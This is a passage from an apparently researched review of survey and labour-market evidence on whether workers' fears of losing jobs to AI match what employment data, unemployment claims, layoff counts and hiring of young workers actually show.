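The survey covers about 1,300 household heads, some of whom do not work, but a rise from 5% to 10% is too large to be due to chance. The rise also appeared in nearly every industry, age group and level of education. The share who were worried rose most sharply among people with doctorates, from zero in 2024 to 14% in 2025, though the sample includes few of them.

That doesn't mean workers thought their risk had doubled. A person who moves from 3 to 4 on the scale goes from being counted as not worried to worried, so a small shift in feeling across many people can double the worried share. The statement also has no time limit, so a worker who agrees with it might be thinking of the next year or the next twenty. Respondents stay in the New York Fed's panel for up to a year, so the two waves consist almost entirely of different people, and the surveys cannot show who became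 more worried or what happened to the 5% who already were.

The share expecting some harm to their own working life rose less steeply, from about 11% to 18%. This wider measure adds people who worried about lower pay, or who were considering other work and did not think they could adapt to AI.

In December 2024, only 6 to 7% of people in the Michigan survey thought they were more likely than not to lose their job within five years for any reason. Almost as many, 5%, worried about AI at that time. But people can worry about job loss even if they think the chance is well below 50%, so the two groups may not have been the same people.

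### Why people fear more for others

In the Boston Fed's 2025 survey, about 10% of workers worried about losing their own job to AI, but 60% expected it to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry, a gap of about 50 percentage points. The gap was wider in trade, manufacturing and transportation, where 3% worried about their own job and 65% expected cuts in their industry. It was narrower in educational services, where 2% worried about their own job and 30% expected cuts.

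Several features of the questions would produce a gap of this size even if every worker judged the future perfectly, so the gap is not necessarily a sign of wishful thinking. A single round of layoffs at one large retailer would make everybody in retail who expected "layoffs" right, although nearly all of them would keep their jobs. Also, 60% is the share who expect something to happen, while 10% is the share who are worried about it, which is a stronger reaction.

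Thresholds matter even more. If AI will displace one worker in ten over some period, and all workers know they face the same 10% risk, they should all say yes when asked whether AI will cost workers their jobs and no when asked whether they are likely to lose their own. The gap between the two questions would be 100 points even though every worker answered correctly.

The same arithmetic applies inside a workplace. Hartley and colleagues also asked workers for the chance that at least one coworker would lose a job to generative AI within two years. If each coworker has an independent 2% risk, the correct answer is 18% for someone with ten coworkers and 64% for someone with 50. A worker with 50 coworkers who answers 2% for herself and 64% for at least one coworker may therefore believe that everyone faces the same risk.

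Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle*, uses a December 2022 Pew survey that asked employed adults whether AI would have a major, minor or no impact over the next 20 years, both on workers generally and on themselves. Excluding people who were unsure, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally and 40% expected one on themselves. Ford tries to learn something from this gap without knowing workers' true risk. Elsewhere he describes the figures as roughly three in four and one in three, which overstates the gap.

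He then estimates what he calls the translation rate, θ, in an equation of the form

personal concern = α + θ × societal concern + controls,

where each kind of concern is 1 for a worker who expects a major impact and 0 for one who does not. The controls include industry, age, income and education. Ford finds a θ of 0.43, so workers who expect a major impact on others are 43 percentage points more likely to expect one on themselves than workers who do not. A θ of 1 would mean that concern for others always brought concern for oneself.

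Ford argues that a θ below 1 is not evidence of bias. Jobs differ in how exposed they are to AI, and a roofer who thinks AI will transform office work can correctly expect it not to affect roofing. Since nobody has yet observed workers' true risk, researchers cannot tell from the size of the gap whether workers are judging their own risk correctly, like the roofer, or denying it, as a copywriter might.

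Ford thinks comparing θ between heavy AI users and other people can separate these explanations. If using AI makes the threat more vivid, heavy users should connect the general risk to themselves more readily. If they use its mistakes to reassure themselves, they should make that connection less readily. If people tend to think that bad things happen to others, as psychologists have found with many other risks, use should make no difference. Ford finds a θ of about 0.51 among heavy users and 0.39 among the rest. He concludes that inexperience sustains the gap and that the gap should narrow as more people use AI.

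The age of the data weakens that conclusion. Pew began interviewing 12 days after ChatGPT's release, yet 35% of the workers in Ford's sample counted as heavy users because they reported using AI several times a day or more. Most of them must have been thinking of other systems, such as voice assistants or recommendations in online shops, which would teach them little about whether AI could do their work. Ford also controls for industry but not for occupation. A bank analyst may both use AI more than the bank's security guard and be more exposed to it, in which case the higher θ reflects accurate judgement and not the effect of use. Finally, a "major impact" can be good or bad, so someone who expects AI to double their pay would give the same answer as someone who expects it to take their job.

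To find a real contradiction, pollsters would have to ask about respondents and about workers in general in the same units. For example, they could ask people for their own chance of losing a job to AI within two years and for the percentage of all workers who will. If every worker judged their own risk correctly, the average of those risks would equal the share of workers who go on to lose their jobs. So if the average answer to the second question were far higher than the average answer to the first, the answers could not all be right. None of the surveys in the table at the start of this section includes both questions.

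The only available average of workers' own estimates comes from Hartley and colleagues' survey. If these estimates were correct, a fifth of them would lose their jobs to generative AI within two years, by March 2028. That is far more drastic than the forecast most adults gave Pew, that the country would have fewer jobs at some point in the next 20 years. It also contrasts with the share of American workers who are worried, which suggests that they see AI as mostly other people's problem. The average is high because a minority of very high answers, some of which may only mean "I don't know", outweighs the many answers near zero.

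## Whether fear is higher where automation is under way

If workers who rate their risk from AI as high are responding to a real threat, most of them should work close to the technology. Economists looked for the same pattern with robots before ChatGPT was released. Workers in Norway were more likely to think a machine could do their tasks where firms had added robots, but workers in Italy felt safer when their own employer brought in new technology.

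### Robots and earlier automation

*Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* (Schwabe and Castellacci, 2020) uses answers that 10,051 employed Norwegians gave between 2016 and 2019. Interviewers asked them whether a machine could do some of their current tasks, and 40% said yes. Schwabe and Castellacci sorted these workers into 16 groups by region and broad sector, and compared their answers with the number of robots that firms had added per thousand workers since 2008. They had only national robot counts for each sector, so they divided these among the regions in proportion to employment.

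Workers were 2.6 percentage points more likely to say yes where robot adoption was one standard deviation higher, after controls for age, sex, education, income, union membership, region and year. Overall, 40% said yes, and the paper's abstract attributes all of that to automation. But by Schwabe and Castellacci's own estimate, the robots added since 2008 account for only about five of those 40 percentage points.

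The estimated effect was about 40% larger among workers without a degree, whose routine tasks are easier to automate, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect differs between graduates and non-graduates. Graduates were slightly more likely to say yes overall, perhaps because they follow the public debate about robots more closely.

Few Norwegians are likely to have seen a robot at work, since the country had only about 1,000 in 2008 and 1,200 in 2017. Schwabe and Castellacci think workers hear about automation from people in similar jobs nearby. In support of this, they find no detectable effect from robots in other sectors of the same region, from robots in the same sector elsewhere, or from robots that firms installed a year later. However, workers who think a machine could do some of their tasks do not necessarily expect to lose their jobs. In Norway, such workers did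 tend to worry more about job loss, but the paper does not report whether robots raised that worry directly.

Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues (2021), in *The reassuring effect of firms' technological innovations on workers' job insecurity*, used a 2018 survey of about 45,000 Italians. Interviewers asked employees how confident they were of keeping their job for the next 12 months, how afraid they were of losing it, and whether their employer had introduced any technology in the past two years. Workers whose employer had introduced technology had about 30% lower odds of reporting less confidence and 17% lower odds of reporting more fear. The comparison holds constant the worker's personality, occupation and contract, and the firm's size, sector and recent hiring and firing.

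Even workers whose employer had bought robots or other machines specifically to do human tasks felt less insecure about the next 12 months than workers in firms without new technology, unless they knew of dismissals caused by such machines. Those who knew of dismissals had about 15% higher odds of giving a more insecure answer than workers in firms without new technology, though this difference could be due to chance. Those who knew of none had 25% lower odds. Training also seemed to reassure people. Compared with firms without new technology, the odds were 34% lower where the employer had trained staff to use the new technology and 19% lower where it had not.

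Caselli and colleagues suggest that workers take investment as a sign that the firm is healthy and intends to keep producing. But only people with jobs were asked about technology, so the data leave out those whom a machine had put out of work, and the workers who remained had reason to feel safe. Each person also answered only once, so the data cannot show whether new technology made workers feel safer or whether successful firms have both secure workers and new machines.

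In Italy, workers' job insecurity did not depend on how many of their occupation's tasks robots could do. Caselli and colleagues also cite a German study by Dengler and Gundert, which found that workers whose tasks computers could do felt no less secure than others.

The Norwegian and Italian results can both be right. Norwegians were mostly reacting to robots in other firms, and a competitor's robots may threaten a worker's job more than the employer's own robots do.

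### Occupations that AI can do

White-collar workers fear being replaced by AI more than manual and service workers do. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This matches research on which tasks AI can do. The gap may be smaller within each country, because the Indian sample was unusually worried about automation and 84% white-collar.

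Hartley and colleagues used an exposure score that rates the extent to which language models could halve the time an occupation's tasks take. On average, workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 21%, compared with 16% among those in less exposed occupations. The difference is in the expected direction but modest. About three-quarters of the risk that more exposed workers report seems to have little to do with their exposure, since less exposed workers report that much too.

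Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found a steeper pattern among users of Claude, the company's AI model. It measures exposure by the share of an occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. When exposure was ten percentage points higher, the share of users who described a threat to their own job was 1.3 points higher. The most exposed quarter mentioned such a threat three times as often as the least exposed quarter. However, nobody asked these users directly about job loss. Anthropic used Claude to infer their occupations and fears from open-ended answers, so part of the pattern may reflect who chose to talk about work.

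### Heavy users and what they use AI for

Workers who use AI more also fear it more, even within the same broad occupation. Among people in Hartley and colleagues' survey who used generative AI at work, ten more hours of use a week was associated with a stated risk 3.2 points higher, after controlling for occupational group, age, sex, race and education. The median user reported five hours a week, so for most people, differences in use correspond to a difference of only a point or two in their answers. Some of the link could come from people who give high numbers to every question, or from frightened workers who practise with AI to keep up.

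Makridis reports a stronger relation in Gallup's surveys. People who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear that their job would disappear within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Well-structured management seemed to prevent this added fear, much as training reassured Italians. Gallup also found that 23% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI thought it at least somewhat likely that their job would disappear within five years, compared with 18% of all employees. This is the reverse of the Italian result, but it may only show that organisations with many office workers adopted AI first.

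Hartley and colleagues also divided users at the median stated risk and compared the tasks for which each half used AI.

| Task | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
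| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

They argue that people who draft text with AI find it helpful, while those who watch it do technical work see that it can do a central part of their job. Their figures for single occupations give this argument little support. Among software developers, 56% of AI users programmed with it, yet they put their risk at 26%, about the same as the 25% average for all users. Writing was the most common use among secretaries, lawyers and university teachers of health subjects, but their average stated risks differed widely, at 28%, 11% and 4%. Lawyers and university teachers may feel safe for reasons unrelated to how they use AI, and the table doesn't control for occupation. Some respondents also interpreted the tasks loosely. Four of the ten electricians in the sample said they used AI for programming.

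### Feeling more productive

The Boston Fed asked workers how strongly they agreed that AI had made them more productive. Fear was highest among those who were neutral. The estimates cover workers with some contact with AI, and control for income, location, industry, age, education and sex.

| "AI has made me more productive" | Share of these workers | Worried about losing job to AI | Faced new, unmanageable expectations |
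|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

The economists who ran the survey think people who strongly disagreed mostly have jobs that AI does not fit well, because hardly any of them had handed tasks over to it. Neutral workers had handed over some tasks but gained little, and may have felt they were falling behind. The low level of fear among people who strongly agreed is less certain. The survey covers about 1,300 household heads, so this group has fewer than 80 people, and at most about five of them were worried.

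Anthropic's interviews show nearly the reverse. Users whom AI had slowed down, including some artists and writers, were more likely to describe a threat to their job. Among everyone else, fear rose steadily with the time AI saved. Saving time may differ from feeling productive, since a worker who finishes a day's work in an hour may wonder whether the employer still needs them full time.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which uses another survey, has findings closer to the Boston Fed's. It links answers from about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude. Those who delegated the most to Claude expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year, but they were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. About 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Another 23% were managers, and a manager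 who owns the business can delegate to AI without fearing dismissal.

### Why one survey finds more fear among non-users

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American policy organisation, surveyed over 1,500 workers and found more fear among those who don't use AI. According to EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 24% of workers saw AI as a threat to their own career. Non-users were 18 percentage points more likely than users to see it that way, and 31 points more likely to see it as a threat to jobs in general. EIG suggests that people who use AI see its limitations and so fear it less.

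| Source | People compared | What they assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | Users at work and non-users | Chance of losing own job to generative AI | 25% for users, 18% for non-users |
| Makridis | Frequent and occasional users | Own job disappearing within five years | Frequent users over twice as likely to fear it |
| Jacobs | Users at work and others, Denmark and India | Threat of AI to own job | Higher among users |
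| EIG | People who use no AI, and all users | Harm to own career or job satisfaction | Non-users 18 points more likely to expect it |

The wording probably explains much of the conflict. EIG asked people whether AI was an opportunity, roughly neutral, or a threat that could harm their "career opportunities and/or job satisfaction". A programmer who enjoys using AI could reasonably choose "opportunity" even if she sees a 25% chance that she will lose her job to it, and a nurse who feels sure of her job could choose "threat" because she dislikes AI. Jacobs also finds that attitudes and expectations can differ, as in Denmark and India, where people who used AI at work saw a greater threat to their own job but less harm to society.

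EIG also defined use more broadly, counting both the half of its respondents who used AI for personal tasks and the 36% who used it for their job. A roofer who uses ChatGPT only to plan holidays is therefore a user in EIG's survey but not in Hartley and colleagues' figures. Dislike of AI may also lead people to avoid it, rather than result from not using it.

Differences between the samples are a less likely explanation, because both surveys covered American workers and an 18-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 1,500.

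Better controls would not remove the conflict either. AI users tend to have jobs that AI can do, so they have more reason to fear job loss. Comparing users and non-users in the same occupation should therefore shrink the seven-point gap in Hartley and colleagues' survey but widen the gap in EIG's. Makridis's result does not contradict EIG's, because it leaves out people who never use AI.

Answers to EIG's questions seem to reflect people's general outlook more than their expectations of job loss. Pessimistic beliefs, such as that America no longer values hard work or that good jobs are hard to find, accounted for 45% of the variation in career fears that EIG's model could explain. AI use accounted for 38%, and characteristics such as age, income and education for 17%. The questions about job loss are more relevant to predicting displacement, and on most of those, people who use AI more are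 more afraid.

### What workers can learn from using AI

Workers could become more afraid as they use AI even if no employer planned to replace anyone. A programmer who watches AI write code learns that it can do part of her job, but she learns little about whether she will be dismissed. She will lose her job only if her employer uses AI for that work, needs less labour as a result, dismisses people instead of reassigning them, and chooses her.

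*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares AI users with similar non-users among 26,104 people in Europe who use computers at work. Users were 12.9 percentage points more likely to report that AI had removed some of their tasks, but also 10.1 points more likely to report that it had created new ones. A worker who notices only the lost tasks will therefore overestimate the danger to their job.

Hartley and colleagues think that workers judge their risk by what they have seen AI do, but acknowledge not knowing whether the resulting fears are accurate. People Matters, a trade publication, reports that in Gallup's data, technology workers who used AI at least monthly had a predicted layoff risk of about 6%, compared with 18% for those who used it less. If that holds more widely, the heavy users who fear AI most are less likely to be laid off than their colleagues, and using AI could be misleading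 workers about who is most at risk.

Workers in exposed occupations may also be more afraid for reasons other than AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) shows that the risk of unemployment in these occupations began to rise before ChatGPT's release. Workers may have felt less secure because, for example, demand for their work had fallen, and blamed AI because the question named it. If so, they could be right that they are likely to lose their jobs but wrong about the cause.

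## Whether the feared AI job losses appear in employment data

Hartley and colleagues compare workers' fear of AI with what has happened to jobs since ChatGPT's release, and conclude that the fears "are not borne out". Their evidence shows only that, up to late 2025, workers in occupations exposed to AI did not lose their jobs detectably more often than others. Studies with data from 2026 also find few layoffs that appear to result from AI. But some find a growing shortfall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, apparently because employers are hiring fewer of them.

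### Occupations before and after ChatGPT

Hartley and colleagues measure how much job postings and job losses changed in each occupation after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They then check whether the change was larger in occupations where language models can do more of the work. They estimate the equation

outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × exposure × after + error,

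where "after" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. The occupation effect removes lasting differences, such as the high turnover of kitchen staff. The month effect removes anything that changes all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown. β is then the extra change, after ChatGPT's release, in an occupation with one more unit of exposure. It measures the effect of AI only if more and less exposed occupations would otherwise have followed parallel paths.

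To make the results easier to read, Hartley and colleagues convert the exposure score into predicted adoption, the share of an occupation's workers who would use generative AI if adoption depended only on the score. They don't use actual adoption because firms may push staff to use AI when business is bad, and falling demand would then cause both the adoption and the job losses.

The data on postings come from Lightcast, which collects online job advertisements. The data on job losses come from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, in which researchers can link a person's answers from one month to the next. The table shows the change associated with ten percentage points more predicted adoption, with standard errors in brackets. The second column replaces the main exposure score with one from Anthropic that is based largely on how people use Claude.

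| Outcome | Main exposure score | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −2.7% (2.7) | −11% (3.9) |
| Moving from work into unemployment, per month | +0.14 points (0.12) | +0.24 points (0.24) |
| Moving from work out of the labour force, per month | +0.03 points (0.07) | −0.01 points (0.15) |

Chance could explain all three results that use the main score. The true change in postings could be between a fall of about 8% and a rise of about 3%. The estimated rise in moves into unemployment is about an eighth of the usual monthly rate of 1.1%, but it is barely larger than its standard error.

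The 11% fall in postings found when exposure is measured with Anthropic's score is too large to put down to chance. In their conclusion, Hartley and colleagues write that their results hold with an alternative exposure measure, but this is true only of job losses, not postings. Elsewhere they discount the fall because a score based on actual AI use may be highest where employers were already trying to cut labour costs.

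*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, gives a stronger reason to discount Hartley and colleagues' result. It also uses Anthropic's score and Lightcast's postings, but starts in 2018 instead of 2021. Postings in highly exposed occupations did fall relative to others, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release and did not clearly speed up afterwards. The gap stopped growing after 2023, although AI kept improving and more firms adopted it. Hartley and colleagues compare the average before the release with the average after it, so they would attribute to AI a decline that was already under way.

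A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, also finds little sign of falling demand for workers. Postings for software developers, an occupation highly exposed to AI, grew faster over the latest year than postings for other occupations. Firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years, though firms that were already expanding may have been more likely to adopt it.

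### How much job loss the result leaves room for

Hartley and colleagues' data on outcomes end before most of the forecasts begin, with job postings running to February 2025 and job transitions to November 2025. The average fear of 20% comes from forecasts workers made in March 2026 for the period to March 2028. Some AI users made their forecasts a year earlier, but those run to March 2027. The data can therefore show that AI had not caused large job losses by late 2025, but they cannot show that the forecasts are wrong.

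The estimates are also consistent with more job loss than "not borne out" suggests, because small monthly differences add up. The next table converts the monthly estimates to two-year estimates, assuming the extra risk is the same every month. The upper limits are the top of the 95% confidence interval. The last two rows show how large the monthly difference would have to be to match workers' fears.

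| | Extra risk per month | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten points more predicted adoption, estimate | 0.14 points | 3.3% |
| Ten points more predicted adoption, upper limit | 0.37 points | 8.5% |
| Most exposed quarter of occupations against least exposed, estimate | 0.20 points | 4.7% |
| Most exposed quarter of occupations against least exposed, upper limit | 0.58 points | 13% |
| Needed to match the gap in fear between more and less exposed workers | 0.21 points | 5% |
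| Needed to match the average fear | 0.93 points | 20% |

A ten-point difference in predicted adoption corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 in exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is therefore compatible with an additional one in twelve workers losing their jobs to AI over two years in an exposed occupation, compared with an occupation scoring 0.3 lower. That would be serious displacement, though well short of what the most fearful workers expect.

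Workers in more exposed occupations put their risk of job loss five percentage points higher than other workers do. If they were right, their monthly risk of unemployment would be about 0.21 points higher. The estimate for the most exposed quarter of occupations is 0.20 points, but the data fit a difference of zero almost as well, so this test can't show whether the workers are right or wrong.

The test cannot check the 16% risk that even less exposed workers report, because if AI raised job loss by the same amount in every occupation, the month effect would absorb the whole increase. Simple totals are more useful here. For 20% of workers to lose their jobs to AI within two years, nearly 1% would have to lose one every month. Only about 1.1% of workers move into unemployment each month for any reason, so AI would have to account for most of these moves. The comparison is rough because it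 misses people who go straight from one job to another. Still, AI was almost certainly not displacing workers in 2025 at the rate they expect for 2026 to 2028.

Comparing occupations also can't show whether the most fearful workers in each one are more likely to lose their jobs than their peers. For example, copywriters who put their risk at 50% could lose their jobs three times as often as those who put it at 5%, even if copywriters overall lose their jobs no more often than roofers.

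### Unemployment claims and announced layoffs

Unemployment insurance claims are closer to what workers fear, because people in California can generally collect benefits only if they lost their job through no fault of their own. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts new claims by how exposed the claimant's last occupation is to AI. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, but the researchers find no statistically significant increase.

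Claims did rise in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree from highly exposed occupations, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area. However, the steepest increase came within eight months of ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised work around it. Technology companies were also cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic is a less convincing explanation for claims that remained high into 2026, but they do not confidently attribute those claims to AI.

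Hyman and colleagues tested whether claims would reveal AI layoffs by looking at six large employers that had announced mass layoffs and linked them to AI. Claims from these employers' workers rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, mostly from people in exposed occupations, and an estimated 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. A large wave of AI layoffs in California should therefore be visible in the claims.

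The feared wave of AI job losses had not appeared by autumn 2026. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which is updated monthly, reports a seasonally adjusted three-month average for October of about 49,800 new unemployment claims a month from workers in highly exposed occupations, down 1.3% from September. When exposure was measured by use of Claude, the average was 64,500, down 2%. Both changes were within the normal range.

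Companies' announcements suggest a similar scale. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million employees. The monthly numbers vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

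These counts can be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or too low, because a company may not mention AI when it is the real reason. Andy Challenger, an executive at the tracking firm, argues that the money for these roles is going to AI whether or not AI takes over the work. If an employer dismisses a marketing team to pay for computing power, AI has in one sense caused the job losses, but the team's exposure scores would not have shown that risk.

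One study of the household survey, Dominski and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), does find that employment fell, unemployment rose and people worked shorter hours in occupations where exposure to AI had risen more. It compares the six months from October 2022 with the same months two years later. Dominski and Lee measured exposure by having AI models estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do at successive stages of its development.

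Unemployment in the exposed occupations can rise even if Hartley and colleagues are right that layoffs did not. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation, so an occupation's unemployment rate also goes up when people take longer to find their next job. If employers dismiss as many programmers as before but hire fewer, unemployment among programmers will rise without an increase in job loss. A comparison of two periods also can't show whether the exposed occupations were already in decline before the first period.

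### Young workers

The clearest change in employment since ChatGPT's release is among people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a payroll company, for firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers therefore find no sign of job losses across the economy.

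Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or being dismissed. The shortfall is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

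Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and the gap shrinks after controlling for the education each occupation requires. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Both findings make AI a more plausible cause.

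Young workers' relative employment in industries now exposed to generative AI also fell around two earlier recessions, before the technology existed. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compare the change in young people's employment in exposed industries with the change in other industries, then subtract the same difference for older workers. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% between 2021–22 and late 2025, compared with about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and about 18% after the 2008–09 recession.

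The earlier declines accompanied recessions, in which exposed industries cut older workers too. This time there was no recession, and older workers' employment in these industries held steady or rose slightly. Meng and Chen also find that the recent decline is larger than is typical outside downturns. The decline among young workers is therefore unusual, but its cause could be AI, the end of the pandemic hiring boom or higher interest rates. Data from the household survey through September 2026 provide weaker evidence, showing a relative fall of about 12% by one method and an imprecise 2% by another.

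Meng and Chen also show why it is hard to tell whether lower hiring or more departures caused the decline. Suppose a call centre takes on ten trainees in January and four leave by March. Counting everybody gives ten hires and four departures, while counting only those still there at the end of March gives six hires and no departures. If the centre takes on six the next year and all stay, hiring has fallen by four on the first count and not at all on the second. In the recent American data, hires who stay to the end of the quarter account for part of young workers' relative decline, which is consistent with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' explanation. But Meng and Chen think only employers' own records of recruitment and departures could confirm that explanation.

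Two other findings seem to contradict the idea that employers have stopped hiring beginners. Liberty Street Economics finds that postings for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations have moved roughly together. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, relative either to earlier summers or to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but are not looking for one raises the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate still shows no significant increase.

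These results conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who cannot get a job as a programmer may work in a shop or a hospital instead, so she would be missing from the exposed occupation without being unemployed. Employment of young people did grow in less exposed occupations. Employers may also leave advertised junior positions unfilled or give them to experienced workers.

Studies that compare firms with and without AI could more directly separate its effect from that of a weak job market, but their results conflict. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard used administrative records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Hyman and colleagues cite them as finding that firms adopting AI do not significantly change their employment, and Meng and Chen report that a 2026 paper by the same economists finds no decline in early-career jobs linked to adoption. Meng and Chen also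 cite an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that adopting firms hired fewer juniors, and another which found that firms adopting Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. Even good comparisons can miss some effects, for example if a firm without AI stops hiring because it is losing customers to a firm that has it.

### Fewer jobs without layoffs

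An employer can use AI to reduce its workforce without dismissing anybody. Suppose 15 people leave a department of 100 every year to retire, move or take a better job. If the employer used to replace all 15 but replaces only five a year after introducing AI, the department will have 80 people two years later. If a pollster had asked the original 100 how likely they were to lose their job to AI within those two years, all of them would have been correct to answer zero.

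The 20 people whom the employer would otherwise have hired lose out. When the pollster called, some of them were students, some were unemployed and some worked elsewhere. A survey of employed people leaves out the students and the unemployed, and covers only the current jobs of the rest. None of the 20 has been displaced from a job, although the employer now needs less labour. Neither Hartley and colleagues' data on job losses nor California's unemployment claims would show this change. Many young people haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits anyway.

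Recent estimates suggest that many more jobs may have been lost through a lack of hiring than through layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The study finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. That gap is about seven times the number of layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. The researchers attribute it to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs.

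The 1.5 million figure depends on extending an old trend and is not an estimate of the effect of AI. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023. Firms can easily cut that many jobs over three and a half years by not replacing people who leave. The study also finds that in industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

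In June 2026, Goldman Sachs used a model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, Lichtenberg reports. The estimate includes jobs that employers chose not to fill, and it is about twice the average number of monthly layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. It is still less than 1% of the 1.3 million workers a month who would have to lose their jobs to AI for job losses to match workers' average fear.

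Slow hiring also affects people who have jobs, because it makes a lost job harder to replace. A programmer may be no more likely to be dismissed than in 2022 but may need much longer to find another position. If she tells a pollster that she is worried about losing her job to AI, she may be responding to the longer search rather than to a higher risk of dismissal. Her worry would then be reasonable, but a high estimate of her chance of losing her job would be wrong.

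Employers can reduce staff this way only as fast as people leave. If AI cut the need for labour by 30% within a year, a firm that loses 15% of its staff annually would have to dismiss people or pay for workers it did not need. Few layoffs in the first years of a technology are therefore weak evidence that there will be few later. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects both hiring and firing to remain low through 2027, with AI displacing more workers in the years after that. If so, most of the displacement will come after the period covered by the forecasts workers made in March 2026, which ends in March 2028.

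## Whether fear of AI follows the news

Far more Americans fear losing a job to AI than have lost one to it, so their own job losses can't explain the fear, but news coverage might. News can change how much workers fear for their jobs without making their fears less accurate. A bank clerk who reads that her employer plans to close half its branches, for example, becomes both more afraid and better informed. To show that news misleads workers, researchers need evidence that it raises fear when the risk has not changed, or that it raises fear most among the people with the least reason to be afraid.

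Some workers feared robots well before ChatGPT, even in industries that did not use them. Carrier Management (2022) reports that a team led by the management researcher Kai Chi Yam found this insecurity in the United States and parts of Asia. Yam called many of these fears "rather subjective", because robots had not yet taken many American jobs. Workers in industries without robots must have heard about them elsewhere. Their fears could still have been justified, since those industries may adopt robots later.

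### A peak in Latin America

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, track fear of losing jobs to AI and robots using the Latinobarómetro, a Latin American opinion survey. Their data cover 48,403 people in 16 countries in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023. Fear peaked in 2018, when 84% agreed or strongly agreed that robots could take jobs. In most countries it fell in 2020 and rose modestly in 2023. Cremaschi and colleagues think heightened media attention and a change in the question likely caused the 2018 peak.

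Media attention was not measured, so that part of the explanation is a guess, but the survey question did change. In 2017 interviewers asked whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they create. In 2018 they asked whether robots would take the respondent's job or a family member's, and in 2020 and 2023 they asked only about the respondent's own job, within ten years. As with the American polls, these questions would produce different levels of fear even if nobody changed their mind.

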